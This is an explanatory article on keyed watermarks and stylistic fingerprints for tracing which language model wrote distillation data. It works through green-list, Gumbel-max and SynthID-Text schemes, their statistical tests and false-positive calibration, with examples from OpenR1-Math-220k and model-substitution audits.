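# Watermarks and Fingerprints for Tracing Which Model Generated Training Text

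## Reasoning traces, distillation and the question of origin

Text watermarks and model fingerprints are statistical signals that help identify which language model produced a piece of text. A watermark is a pattern in word choice that a model's operator plants with a secret key and later tests for with the same key. A fingerprint is a pattern in wording or probabilities that distinguishes one model from others without anyone having planted it. Developers designed watermarks chiefly to tell machine-written text from human writing, and their use on training data is newer. Many language models are now trained partly on text that other models wrote, including long worked solutions to problems, and people who assemble, buy or screen such text often have only a label to indicate its source.

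### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes fresh scores for the longer text. The probability of token $j$, with logit $z_j$, is

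$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Lowering the temperature makes the output more predictable, and near zero the top token wins every time.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty the draw contains:

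$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. In the three-token example, it falls from 0.83 to 0.44 as the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5. The last word of "seven times eight is fifty-six" is a forced token, with entropy near zero. In "the result looks too large, so I will check it", the word "check" is a free choice, since "recompute" or "revisit" would have worked equally well.

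A reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, and most of its tokens are forced. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics at a temperature of 1 and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a fair coin toss. The uncertain tokens were typically connectives and openings such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas were close to certain. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy.

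This matters for origin because a signal can only be planted where the model could have written something else. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark built at Meta whose average detection score has a guaranteed minimum that rises with the entropy of the text.

### How a distillation corpus comes about

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps for distilling reasoning. A developer first gives the teacher a set of good questions and samples its worked answers, then trains the student to predict each token of those answers from the text before it. The developer needs only the text, not the teacher's parameters, so collections of traces can circulate as separate products.

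The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with its reasoning model R1. According to *Open R1* (2025), a progress report by Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and datasets, DeepSeek generated 600,000 reasoning traces and trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. One of these models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and outscored larger models. DeepSeek released the smaller models but not the traces, so others began generating their own traces.

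Hugging Face's version is OpenR1-Math-220k. The team took 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, a collection of mathematics problems with reference answers, and had R1 solve each one twice, or in some cases four times. Every prompt began with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The team used DeepSeek's recommended sampling settings, which, according to NVIDIA, means a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for the R1 series. They allowed up to 16,000 tokens per trace because a quarter of the problems needed more than 8,000. The work took a few days on 512 graphics processors and yielded 800,000 traces.

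The team then filtered the traces with a program named Math Verify, which extracted the final answer from each trace and compared it with the reference. At least one trace passed for 55% of the problems. Math Verify could not parse some reference answers, so the team also gave a subset of the rejects to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with a prompt to compare final answers and ignore differences in format. This recovered 28,000 problems. The published set holds about 220,000 problems in two parts, a default one of 94,000 and an extended one of 131,000 that includes easier material. A 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on the default part scored 90.6% on MATH-500, a standard test, against 91.6% for DeepSeek's own student of that size. The gap was wider on the 2024 AIME, at 36.7% against 43.3%.

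Both filters checked final answers, not which model wrote the reasoning, so a trace from any other model would have passed if its boxed answer was right. The link to R1 comes from the release page, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math*, which labels the corpus "distilled from DeepSeek-R1". There is good reason to believe this label because Hugging Face ran the published model on its own machines and released the generation scripts and the unfiltered output. A buyer who receives a similar file from a stranger has only the text and the label.

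### Why the author matters

Someone who screens a corpus for poisoned traces (ones that a third party wrote or altered to teach the student something unwanted) wants to know at least that the named teacher wrote the traces attributed to it. The label can be wrong about this even when nobody lies. barozp's *Qwen3.8 27B Opus Distill v2*, from August 2026, describes an earlier model trained on reasoning that supposedly came from Anthropic's Claude Opus. A user reported that certain pairs of instructions, such as "no prose" with "no markdown", made the model re-check itself until it had used all 3,000 tokens of its budget without giving a visible answer. Inspection showed that 83% of the training data came from datasets in which a small auxiliary model had reconstructed the reasoning from compressed summaries. The datasets' pages disclosed this, but the "Opus" label continued to be used without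 that disclosure.

barozp blames the reconstructed traces for the loop, which is plausible though not isolated as a cause. Retraining on a different, genuine set removed the bug but also wiped out the gain on a hard science test. The version that kept most of the gain replaced the reconstructed rows with genuine traces for the same prompts and also dropped 169 rows that showed the looping pattern. The developer found the true source by following rows back to the pages of the datasets they came from, with no statistical test for authorship.

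People who collect reasoning traces through a reseller may name the wrong teacher model in good faith, because the reseller may have substituted another model. Many researchers reach closed models this way, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such "shadow" services in the code behind 187 academic papers. An in-depth audit of three services covered 24 endpoints, each sold as access to a particular model. Of these, 11 failed a fingerprint check and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service, while endpoints sold under that name scored about 37% at all three resellers. The paper cautions that a fingerprint match supports a substitution without proving it, and it does not extend the rate to the other 14 services.

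Merging datasets makes the origin of reasoning traces harder to verify. *Solace 1.0 Omni*, a 2026 release, combines traces labeled GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and several other models, plus a mixture from six models. Anyone who passes on such rows can replace a trace or rewrite part of it without changing the teacher's name in its column.

Permission to train on a reasoning trace can also depend on which model generated it, so two nearly identical traces may carry quite different obligations. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allows the use of its outputs for distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) cites these restrictions as its reason for limiting its distillation experiments to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone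 can download and run.

### Testing a text and testing a trained model

People often confuse two questions about origin: which model wrote a given text or corpus, and whether a developer trained a model on another model's outputs. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ordinary watermark detection, which takes a text as input, from its own test, which takes a model. The test looks for radioactivity, a detectable trace of the watermark that a model inherits from watermarked training text.

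Testing a text for a watermark takes little compute if the tester has the key. The tester splits the text into tokens, recomputes the keyed random numbers for each position and adds up a score, without running the model that wrote the text. A tester who doesn't have the key needs candidate authors, or samples of their writing, to compare the text with.

To test whether a model was trained on a watermarked teacher's outputs, a tester who can read the model's probabilities can use Sander and Fernandez's method, which feeds it text from the teacher and checks whether its predictions lean towards the tokens that the key favours. If the suspect model is available only through a paid interface, the tester has to prompt it and score its outputs. The inherited trace is so faint that the method may score millions of tokens. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues,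 2026) describes a method that needs no key but requires a list of candidate teachers and an earlier checkpoint of the suspect model. It measures how much better the suspect predicts each candidate's outputs than the earlier checkpoint does, and selects the candidate with the largest improvement. Without the checkpoint, raw likelihood never picked the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers in the paper's controlled experiments.

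| | With a secret key | Without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Test on text | The text, the key and the tokenizer | The text, and candidate models or samples of their output |
| Test on a trained model | The suspect model, the key and, for a strong test, watermarked text from the teacher | The suspect model's probabilities, candidate teachers and an earlier checkpoint |

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) use text generated by a student model to try to identify the model that taught it, choosing from a finite list of candidates. They found that overlapping word sequences were unreliable for this and that patterns in parts of speech were more informative.

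The two questions are easy to confuse in TextSeal, which tests for a watermark both in reasoning traces and in the student model trained on them. The experiment uses problems from OpenR1-Math-220k but not the dataset's original traces. Instead, the Meta team had a different teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, write new watermarked solutions to 5,000 of the problems. The results are therefore not evidence about the original traces. Hugging Face's account of how those were generated mentions no watermark, and a keyed test cannot detect a watermark in unmarked text. The test on text is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to train on a corpus, because a model can be tested only after training, and a positive result does not identify the rows responsible.

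### What counts as a match

Either test produces a score, which is meaningful only when compared with what chance would produce. *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026), from the French AI company Mistral, explains this with coin tosses. Someone generates heads and tails from a secret number instead of a coin. The sequence looks random to everybody else, but the holder of the number can replay it. If a stretch of 12 tosses matches the replay exactly, the chance that a fair coin would have done the same is $2^{-12}$, or 1 in 4,096. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the text or model had no connection with the key.

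Real text matches less perfectly because the model's own probabilities also shape each draw, so the test needs more text. Sixty matches in 100 tosses have a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence. Six hundred in 1,000 is the same share, but luck alone would produce at least that many less than once in a billion trials. This calculation assumes that the tosses are independent. A repeated phrase breaks that assumption because the key gives the same numbers each time, so Sander and Fernandez's test counts each combination of context and token only once.

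The false positive rate describes a rule, not a single result, and is the share of unconnected texts or models that the rule wrongly flags. If a tester flags every trace with a p-value below 0.001, and the p-values are sound, the rule will wrongly flag about one unmarked trace in a thousand. In a corpus of 220,000 unmarked traces that is about 220 false alarms, so the tester must either set a much stricter threshold or pool the traces into one test. The tester can check whether the p-values are sound by running the test on unmarked texts, which should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average $-\log_{10} p$ of 0.43. The unwatermarked control traces in the TextSeal experiment averaged 0.39.

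A secret key lets the tester calculate the chance distribution in advance, because unconnected text can match the key only by luck. The tester can't do this with habits, because two models with no teacher in common may share a turn of phrase they learned from the same web pages. Instead, the tester has to estimate the false positive rate from models believed to be unconnected. Rawat and colleagues set their detection threshold on calibration cases of this kind, and they call a model distilled only if tests with two separate sets of prompts identify the same teacher.

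### Mark, habits or records

There are three views on where evidence of origin should come from. The first is that the operator must plant a mark at generation, because only a secret key yields error rates that a tester can compute beforehand. Mistral grants that each model may have its own style but considers reliable detection from style hard. The second view is that a model's stylistic habits are enough, with the great advantage that they are already present in text nobody agreed to mark. The third is that authorship is a fact about the moment a particular model produced a particular trace, so only records made then and kept outside the text (request logs, signed receipts, an honest dataset page) can establish it.

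## The case for keyed watermarks: green lists and Gumbel-max sampling

The case for keyed watermarks is that a tester can calculate their error rate, which isn't possible with a judgement about style. The secret key does not depend on grammar, subject or taste, so the same calculation works for any kind of text. In his UC San Diego course slides, *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, Yu-Xiang Wang (2025) concludes that AI classifiers "do not quite work" and that watermarks are more reliable.

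The two founding schemes date from the months around the release of ChatGPT. Both turn the key and the last few tokens into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Because those tokens remain in the finished text, a tester with the key can recompute the numbers later.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) begins with a crude version of its watermark. Before each token, a program hashes the previous one (scrambles it into a number by a fixed rule) and uses the result to split the vocabulary into green and red lists of equal size. The model may write only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the lists picks a red token about half the time, so their chance of writing $T$ green tokens in a row is about $2^{-T}$. This version is impractical because the preceding text sometimes all but forces the next token. "Obama"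 almost always follows "Barack", and if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else.

The practical version favours green tokens without banning red ones. At each step the program

1. hashes the preceding tokens, with the key, to seed a random number generator;
2. marks a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary green;
3. adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, then converts the logits to probabilities and samples as usual.

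Adding $\delta$ to a green token's logit multiplies its weight by $e^\delta$, which is 7.4 when $\delta$ is 2. Suppose "check" and "recompute" each have a probability of 50% and only "recompute" is green. Its probability rises to 88%. If a red token has a probability of 99.9% and a green alternative has 0.1%, the green token rises only to 0.7%. The watermark signal therefore comes mostly from places where the model has several likely options, and nearly certain tokens rarely change.

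The basic rule uses no secret, so anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a private mode, which adds a secret key to the hash. The argument about origin depends on the private mode, because anyone could write green text under a public rule.

To test a passage of $T$ tokens, the tester counts the green ones, $G$. In unconnected text each token is green with probability $\gamma$, so the expected count is $\gamma T$ and the variance is $T\gamma(1-\gamma)$. The test statistic measures how many standard deviations the count lies above its expected value:

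$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The average by chance would be 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so $z$ is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. The p-value is about 1 in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, which wrote about 500 continuations of news articles, each roughly 200 tokens long. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, the average continuation had 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of the continuations. Halving $\delta$ to 1 reduced the detection rate to 76.7%. The test mostly missed texts where the model had little choice of tokens. In one, the model reproduced a real Australian sports report almost word for word, and $z$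 was −1.13. In another, it continued a hockey report full of date and time stamps, and $z$ was only 2.40.

The paper also proves how the signal depends on this freedom, using a quantity it calls spike entropy. For a step with token probabilities $p_k$,

$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + c\,p_k}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\gamma)(e^\delta - 1)}{1 + (e^\delta - 1)\gamma}$$

and if $S$ averages at least $S^*$ over the text, the expected number of green tokens satisfies

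$$\mathbb{E}[G] \ge \frac{\gamma e^\delta}{1 + (e^\delta - 1)\gamma}\, S^*\, T$$

In the OPT experiment, the fraction was 0.88 and the average spike entropy was 0.807, so the formula guarantees about 142 green tokens out of 200, below the 159.5 observed. If every next token is fully predictable, the guarantee falls to $\gamma T$, the count for unmarked text.

### Gumbel-max sampling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out the other scheme in the autumn of 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. In a talk that November, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he proposed leaving the model's probabilities alone and replacing only the random numbers that the sampling program uses. His OpenAI colleague Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme because, as he explains in an August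 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, other researchers had already absorbed the idea and moved on by the time he began writing one. The written proofs are in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023).

At each step, a keyed function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate token $v$, and returns a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The program then writes the token that maximises

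$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "check" has a probability of 60% and "recompute" 40%, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The results are $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and $0.8^{1/0.4} \approx 0.57$, so the program writes "recompute". A token with a probability of 1% has its number raised to the hundredth power, which shrinks even 0.99 to 0.37. Unlikely tokens can still win, but only with numbers extremely close to 1.

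#### Why the probabilities stay the same

Maximising $R_v^{1/p_v}$ is the same as minimising

$$Z_v = \frac{-\ln R_v}{p_v}$$

If $R_v$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $-\ln R_v$ follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, which describes the wait for an event that occurs at a constant rate of one per unit of time. Dividing by $p_v$ turns it into the wait for an event with rate $p_v$. The program in effect starts one such clock for every token and writes the token whose clock rings first. Among independent clocks, each rings first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate:

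$$P(v \text{ wins}) = \frac{p_v}{\sum_j p_j} = p_v$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so each token wins with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026), in *Watermarking in vLLM*, illustrate this with the words "table", "mat" and "chair" at 18%, 57% and 25%. Over twenty thousand draws, the words came up at close to those rates. They also point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, already samples this way when no watermark is in use. Switching the watermark on changes only where the random numbers come from. The method is named after an equivalent form that adds Gumbel-distributed random noise to the logarithm of each probability.

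#### How the test works

The tester recomputes the keyed number $R_t$ for each token that actually appears in the text and adds up

$$S_T = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - R_t)$$

A token with $R_t = 0.5$ contributes 0.69, one with 0.9 contributes 2.3, and one with 0.99 contributes 4.6. In unmarked text the numbers have nothing to do with the tokens, so each $R_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is $1 - R_t$. Each contribution then follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of $T$ independent contributions of this kind has a Gamma$(T, 1)$ distribution, whose mean and variance both equal $T$. This gives the exact p-value of a score $s$:

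$$p = \frac{\Gamma(T, s)}{\Gamma(T)}$$

where $\Gamma(T,s)$ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard function in statistical software.

Marked text scores higher because the winning tokens tend to have high numbers. The first clock rings at a time $E$ that is exponential with mean 1 whichever token wins, so a winner with probability $p$ has $R = e^{-pE}$. If $p$ is 1, $R$ is an ordinary uniform number and the token carries no signal. The smaller $p$ is, the closer $R$ is to 1. The average contribution is the harmonic number of $1/p$, which is 1 for a token with probability 1, $1 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$ for probability one half, and $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 \approx 2.08$ for probability one quarter.

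That harmonic number is never below $1 + (\pi^2/6 - 1)\ln(1/p)$. The average of $\ln(1/p)$ over the tokens the model might choose is the entropy of the step, so summing over the text gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S_T] \ge T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right) H \approx T + 0.645\,H$$

where $H$ is the total entropy. Fernandez and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, with $p\ln(1/p)$ for each chosen token in place of the entropy.

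A watermarked text of 200 even choices between two tokens has an expected score of 300. Unmarked text of that length averages 200, with a standard deviation of 14, and reaches 300 about three times in ten billion. If all 200 tokens were forced, the average would be 200 with or without the watermark. Since the signal grows with $T$ and the noise only with $\sqrt{T}$, the length needed rises with the inverse square of the entropy per token. By the formula above, the expected score is four standard deviations above chance after at most about 80 tokens of even choices, but this can take up to 8,000 tokens if the average entropy is a tenth as large. The low entropy of reasoning traces is therefore a serious problem for this scheme, as it is for green lists.

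The score uses neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how detection could work on text copied from the middle of an answer, because the probabilities would then look different. Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem his scheme had solved. A tester who has the model and the full context can weight each token by its probability, and Fernandez and colleagues derived the optimal test of this kind. It produced extremely low p-values on unedited text but was fragile, because any edit changes the model's probabilities for later tokens. After an attack, it did no better than the plain score, and sometimes worse.

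### Biased and distortion-free marks

A watermark is distortion-free if each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals the probability the model assigned. Gumbel-max has this property by the argument about clocks, but green lists do not. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 1% and its only rival has 99%, and a coin toss colours each one green or red. With $\delta = 2$, the unlikely token's probability is 6.9% when it alone is green, 0.1% when only its rival is, and 1% when the colours match. The average is 2.3%, more than double the original 1%. This contradicts the 2023 claim by Fernandez and colleagues that the bias of green lists averages out over keys. Sander and colleagues, including Fernandez, class green lists as distorting in their TextSeal paper.

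The loss of quality depends on the strength of the mark and the task. Fernandez and colleagues ran Meta's early LLaMA models on six benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics and programming. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.5% both without a watermark and with Gumbel-max, and 19.1% with green lists seeded by one previous token. On one programming test, green lists lowered its score from 12.8% to 9.8%. The 30-billion-parameter model lost less, going from 32.6% to 32.2%. These losses are modest, but the experiment used $\delta = 1$, half the boost behind the 98.4% detection rate on OPT. Green lists were still the baseline for detecting distillation in 2026, when *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) described a steep trade-off between the quality of the teacher's text and the strength of the signal that reaches a student.

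Defenders of distortion-free watermarks argue that this trade-off is avoidable. Aaronson argues that nearly every output was already one sample from a vast number of roughly equally good possibilities, so the key can influence which one is chosen without a reader noticing. Rialland and colleagues tested a Gumbel-max variant with two keys on Qwen3.5-27B and found differences of at most two percentage points on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, all within the error bars.

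Gumbel-max has a different drawback. Once the key is fixed, sampling is deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. This is a nuisance for chatbot users, but a more serious problem for anyone building a distillation corpus. If R1 had carried a plain Gumbel-max watermark with a single key, the second answer Hugging Face generated with it for each problem would have repeated the first word for word.

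Loops are a related problem. When a phrase recurs, the keyed function returns the same numbers. If the model's probabilities are also similar, the sampler picks the same token again, which extends the repeated phrase and makes the next repetition more likely. Fernandez and colleagues found that with very short contexts, repetition made the text unusable in some settings.

The recurrence also exposes a limit in the definition. Averaging over keys preserves the probability of each token taken alone, but a whole response can still be more or less likely than the model would have made it, because its repeated passages share the same draws. A stricter definition requires the probability of the complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ to survive the averaging:

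$$\mathbb{E}_{K}\left[P_{\text{marked}}(y \mid x, K)\right] = P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

The sampling program can meet this condition by keeping a list of the contexts it has already used and drawing ordinary random numbers whenever one repeats. Sander and colleagues did not use this safeguard in most of their TextSeal experiments, reasoning that repeats are rare when the context is three tokens or longer.

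Even that condition covers only one response at a time, so a user who sends the same prompt twice and gets the same answer twice has good reason to suspect a watermark. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a higher cryptographic standard, under which nobody can detect the mark without the key. Practical systems usually restore only some variety. TextSeal switches at random between two keys during generation, and Mistral picks a hidden set of keys for each request. Each extra key reduces detection power somewhat because the tester does not know which one was used.

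Operators also have less control over the strength of a distortion-free mark. They can strengthen a green-list mark by raising $\delta$ until the wording becomes odder than they will tolerate. Plain Gumbel-max has no such parameter, so they can strengthen it only by raising the temperature, which also changes the text.

### Exact p-values and repeated contexts

Testers know the false-positive rate only if they calculate it correctly, and the early tests calculated it incorrectly. Fernandez and colleagues ran those tests on 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, under ten different keys, which gave a million results for each setting. False positives were far more common than the p-values implied. Earlier work had checked the rate on only about 500 unwatermarked texts, too few to reveal errors at rates such as one in 100,000.

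Part of the problem was the $z$ formula, which treats the count of green tokens as normally distributed. That approximation is accurate near the middle of the distribution but poor far out in the tail, especially for short texts. For example, Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a watermarked passage in which 28 of 36 tokens are green, where chance would give nine, and put the probability of this happening by chance at $6 \times 10^{-14}$. The exact binomial probability is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, nearly 800 times larger. Either figure is overwhelming evidence for a single passage, but an error of that size matters when screening millions of texts against a strict threshold. Fernandez and colleagues replaced the approximation with the exact binomial distribution for green lists and the Gamma distribution for Gumbel-max.

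The other fault was counting a repeated phrase every time it occurred. Suppose one phrase occurs 30 times in 100 tokens of unmarked text, and its last token happens to be green. If half of the other 70 tokens are green, the total is 65 and $z$ is 3, for a p-value of about 0.001. Counting the phrase once leaves 36 green tokens out of 71, and $z$ drops to 0.12. Under another key the phrase might have been red, and the score would have been just as misleadingly low. Repeats produce false alarms because they widen the spread of scores without changing the average. In the worst example that Fernandez and colleagues show, an unwatermarked Wikipedia entry on a genus of insects contained a long run of identical line-break tokens and received a p-value of $10^{-21}$.

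Their remedy is to score each combination of context and token only the first time it appears. With this rule and the exact distributions, the measured false positive rates matched the calculated ones, except for a slight excess when the scheme used no context. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the uncorrected test raised more false alarms than its p-values implied and that skipping repeats largely fixed this. More recently, Sander and colleagues applied the corrected tests to a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false positive rates stayed close to the nominal ones down to about one in 10,000. This result is the best evidence for the main claim made for keyed watermarks, although it comes from encyclopedia articles rather than reasoning traces.

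The rule matters even more for a corpus than for a single passage, because traces from one teacher begin in similar ways and reuse the same connecting phrases thousands of times. A tester who pools the traces has to remove duplicates across the whole pool, so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

A longer context also reduces repeats, because a sequence of five tokens recurs less often than a pair. The drawback is that one altered token then spoils the scores of more tokens after it. If somebody replaces 30% of the tokens at random, a token keeps its original score only if it and its whole context survive. The chance of that is $0.7^2$, or 49%, with a context of one token, and $0.7^5$, or 17%, with a context of four. Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect on answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000:

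| Share of marked answers detected | Context of 1 token: intact | 30% replaced | Context of 4 tokens: intact | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists, $\delta = 3$ | 77% | 30% | 76% | 3% |
| Gumbel-max, temperature 1 | 66% | 20% | 71% | 6% |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three tokens for their basic scheme. They warn against using a single token because an outsider who collects enough text can work out parts of the green lists by counting which words tend to follow which.

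### Separate keys for separate models

An operator who runs several models can give each one its own key, and the test then identifies the model as well as the company. The tester tries all $M$ keys, takes the lowest p-value and corrects it for the number of attempts:

$$p_{\text{overall}} = 1 - (1 - p)^M$$

When a detector tries a thousand keys, a p-value of $10^{-5}$ for one of them becomes about 0.01 after correcting for the number of keys tried. Fernandez and colleagues tested this kind of search with 1,000 keys and 100 texts per key, averaging 149 tokens each. At an overall false positive rate of one in a million, they identified the right key for 51% of the texts marked with Gumbel-max and 59% of those marked with green lists. The other texts fell short of the detection threshold, and no flagged text was matched to the wrong key.

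## SynthID-Text and the watermarks now in use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids the repeated answers of plain Gumbel-max sampling by leaving part of each choice to ordinary chance. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024). Google was already using it in its Gemini chatbot by then, and the researchers believe it was the first text watermark in use at scale.

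### How the tournament chooses a token

SynthID-Text picks each token with a knockout tournament. For a tournament of $m$ rounds, the program

1. hashes the last four tokens with the secret key to get a seed;
2. draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times;
3. uses the seed to give every token a value of 0 or 1 for each round;
4. pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher value in each pair, choosing at random if they tie;
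5. pairs the survivors again, using the next round's values, until one token is left, and writes that token.

A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose the model has three options for the next word, and the key gives them these values:

| Token | Model's probability | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| recompute | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| revisit | 20% | 1 | 1 |

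The program draws "check", "recompute", "check" and "revisit". In round 1, "recompute" beats the first "check" and "revisit" beats the second, both by 1 to 0. In round 2, "revisit" beats "recompute" by 1 to 0, so the program writes "revisit". Another draw under the same key could have produced "check" four times, and the program would then have written "check". The key changes the odds of each word but doesn't determine which one is written, so the same prompt can still lead to different answers.

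Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, and a literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every token. A program can instead calculate how each round changes the odds and draw a single token at the end. Let $g_v$ be the value of token $v$ in the current round, and $G$ the total probability of the tokens whose value is 1. A token with value 0 wins only if its opponent also has value 0, which multiplies its probability by $1 - G$. For a token with value 1 the multiplier is $2 - G$. Both cases fit one formula:

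$$p'_v = p_v\,(1 + g_v - G), \qquad G = \sum_u p_u\, g_u$$

In the example, $G$ is 0.5 in round 1, and the probabilities of "check", "recompute" and "revisit" become 25%, 45% and 30%. After round 2 they are 36%, 20% and 44%. This key more than doubles the chance of "revisit", and other keys would raise the chances of other words. Over all keys, $g_v$ and $G$ both average one half, so $p'_v$ averages $p_v$ and the method is distortion-free.

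That result requires exactly two competitors in each match. With three, a token with a probability of 1% would average 1.24% over all keys after one round if the only other possible token had 99%. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a separate setting for operators who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality. In the standard setting, they also switch off the watermark whenever a four-token context recurs within a response.

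### Two ways to score a text

A tester with the key recomputes the $m$ values of each of the $T$ tokens and takes their average:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $r_t$ is the seed computed from the key and the preceding tokens. In unmarked text the values behave like tosses of a fair coin, so the score averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{mT})$. A text of 200 tokens scored over 30 rounds has 6,000 values, so the standard deviation is 0.0065. A score of 0.52 is 3.1 standard deviations above chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

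The watermark raises the score only where the model had a choice. From the formula for $p'_v$, the average first-round value of a marked token is

$$\frac12 + \frac14\left(1 - \sum_v p_v^2\right)$$

which is 0.5 for a forced token, 0.625 for an even choice between two tokens and never more than 0.75. Later rounds add less, because earlier ones have already tilted the odds towards one token. For the even choice, the second-round value averages 0.609. A tester can allow for this by giving the early rounds more weight.

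Dathathri and colleagues got better detection from a Bayesian detector, which estimates the probability that a text is marked. If $q$ is the share of marked texts that the tester expects beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{marked} \mid g) = \frac{q\,L_1(g)}{q\,L_1(g) + (1-q)\,L_0(g)}$$

where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the probabilities of the observed values in unmarked and marked text. $L_0$ is simple, since every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely. $L_1$ depends on how much choice the model had, and the detector has to learn that from examples of marked and unmarked text.

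This detector's output depends on $q$ and on the training examples, so a given score does not correspond to a fixed false positive rate. An output of 0.99, for example, does not mean that the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. For this reason, Sander and colleagues decline to use it in the TextSeal paper. They also report that its performance fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that they could not reproduce the published results from the description.

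They are right that the detector's output can't be read as an error rate, but a tester could still set a valid threshold. The detector uses only the 0/1 values, which in unmarked text are as random as coin tosses, whatever the subject. Running the trained detector on simulated coin tosses would show how often its output exceeds a given threshold by chance. The number of marked texts it detects would still depend on whether the training examples resembled the corpus.

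### The Gemini experiment and the detection tests

Google ran the largest published test of a text watermark on real users to see whether the watermark affected response quality. It sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that chatbot users did not notice a difference. It is weaker evidence that the watermark preserves the quality of long worked solutions, where one wrong step can spoil an answer that still reads well.

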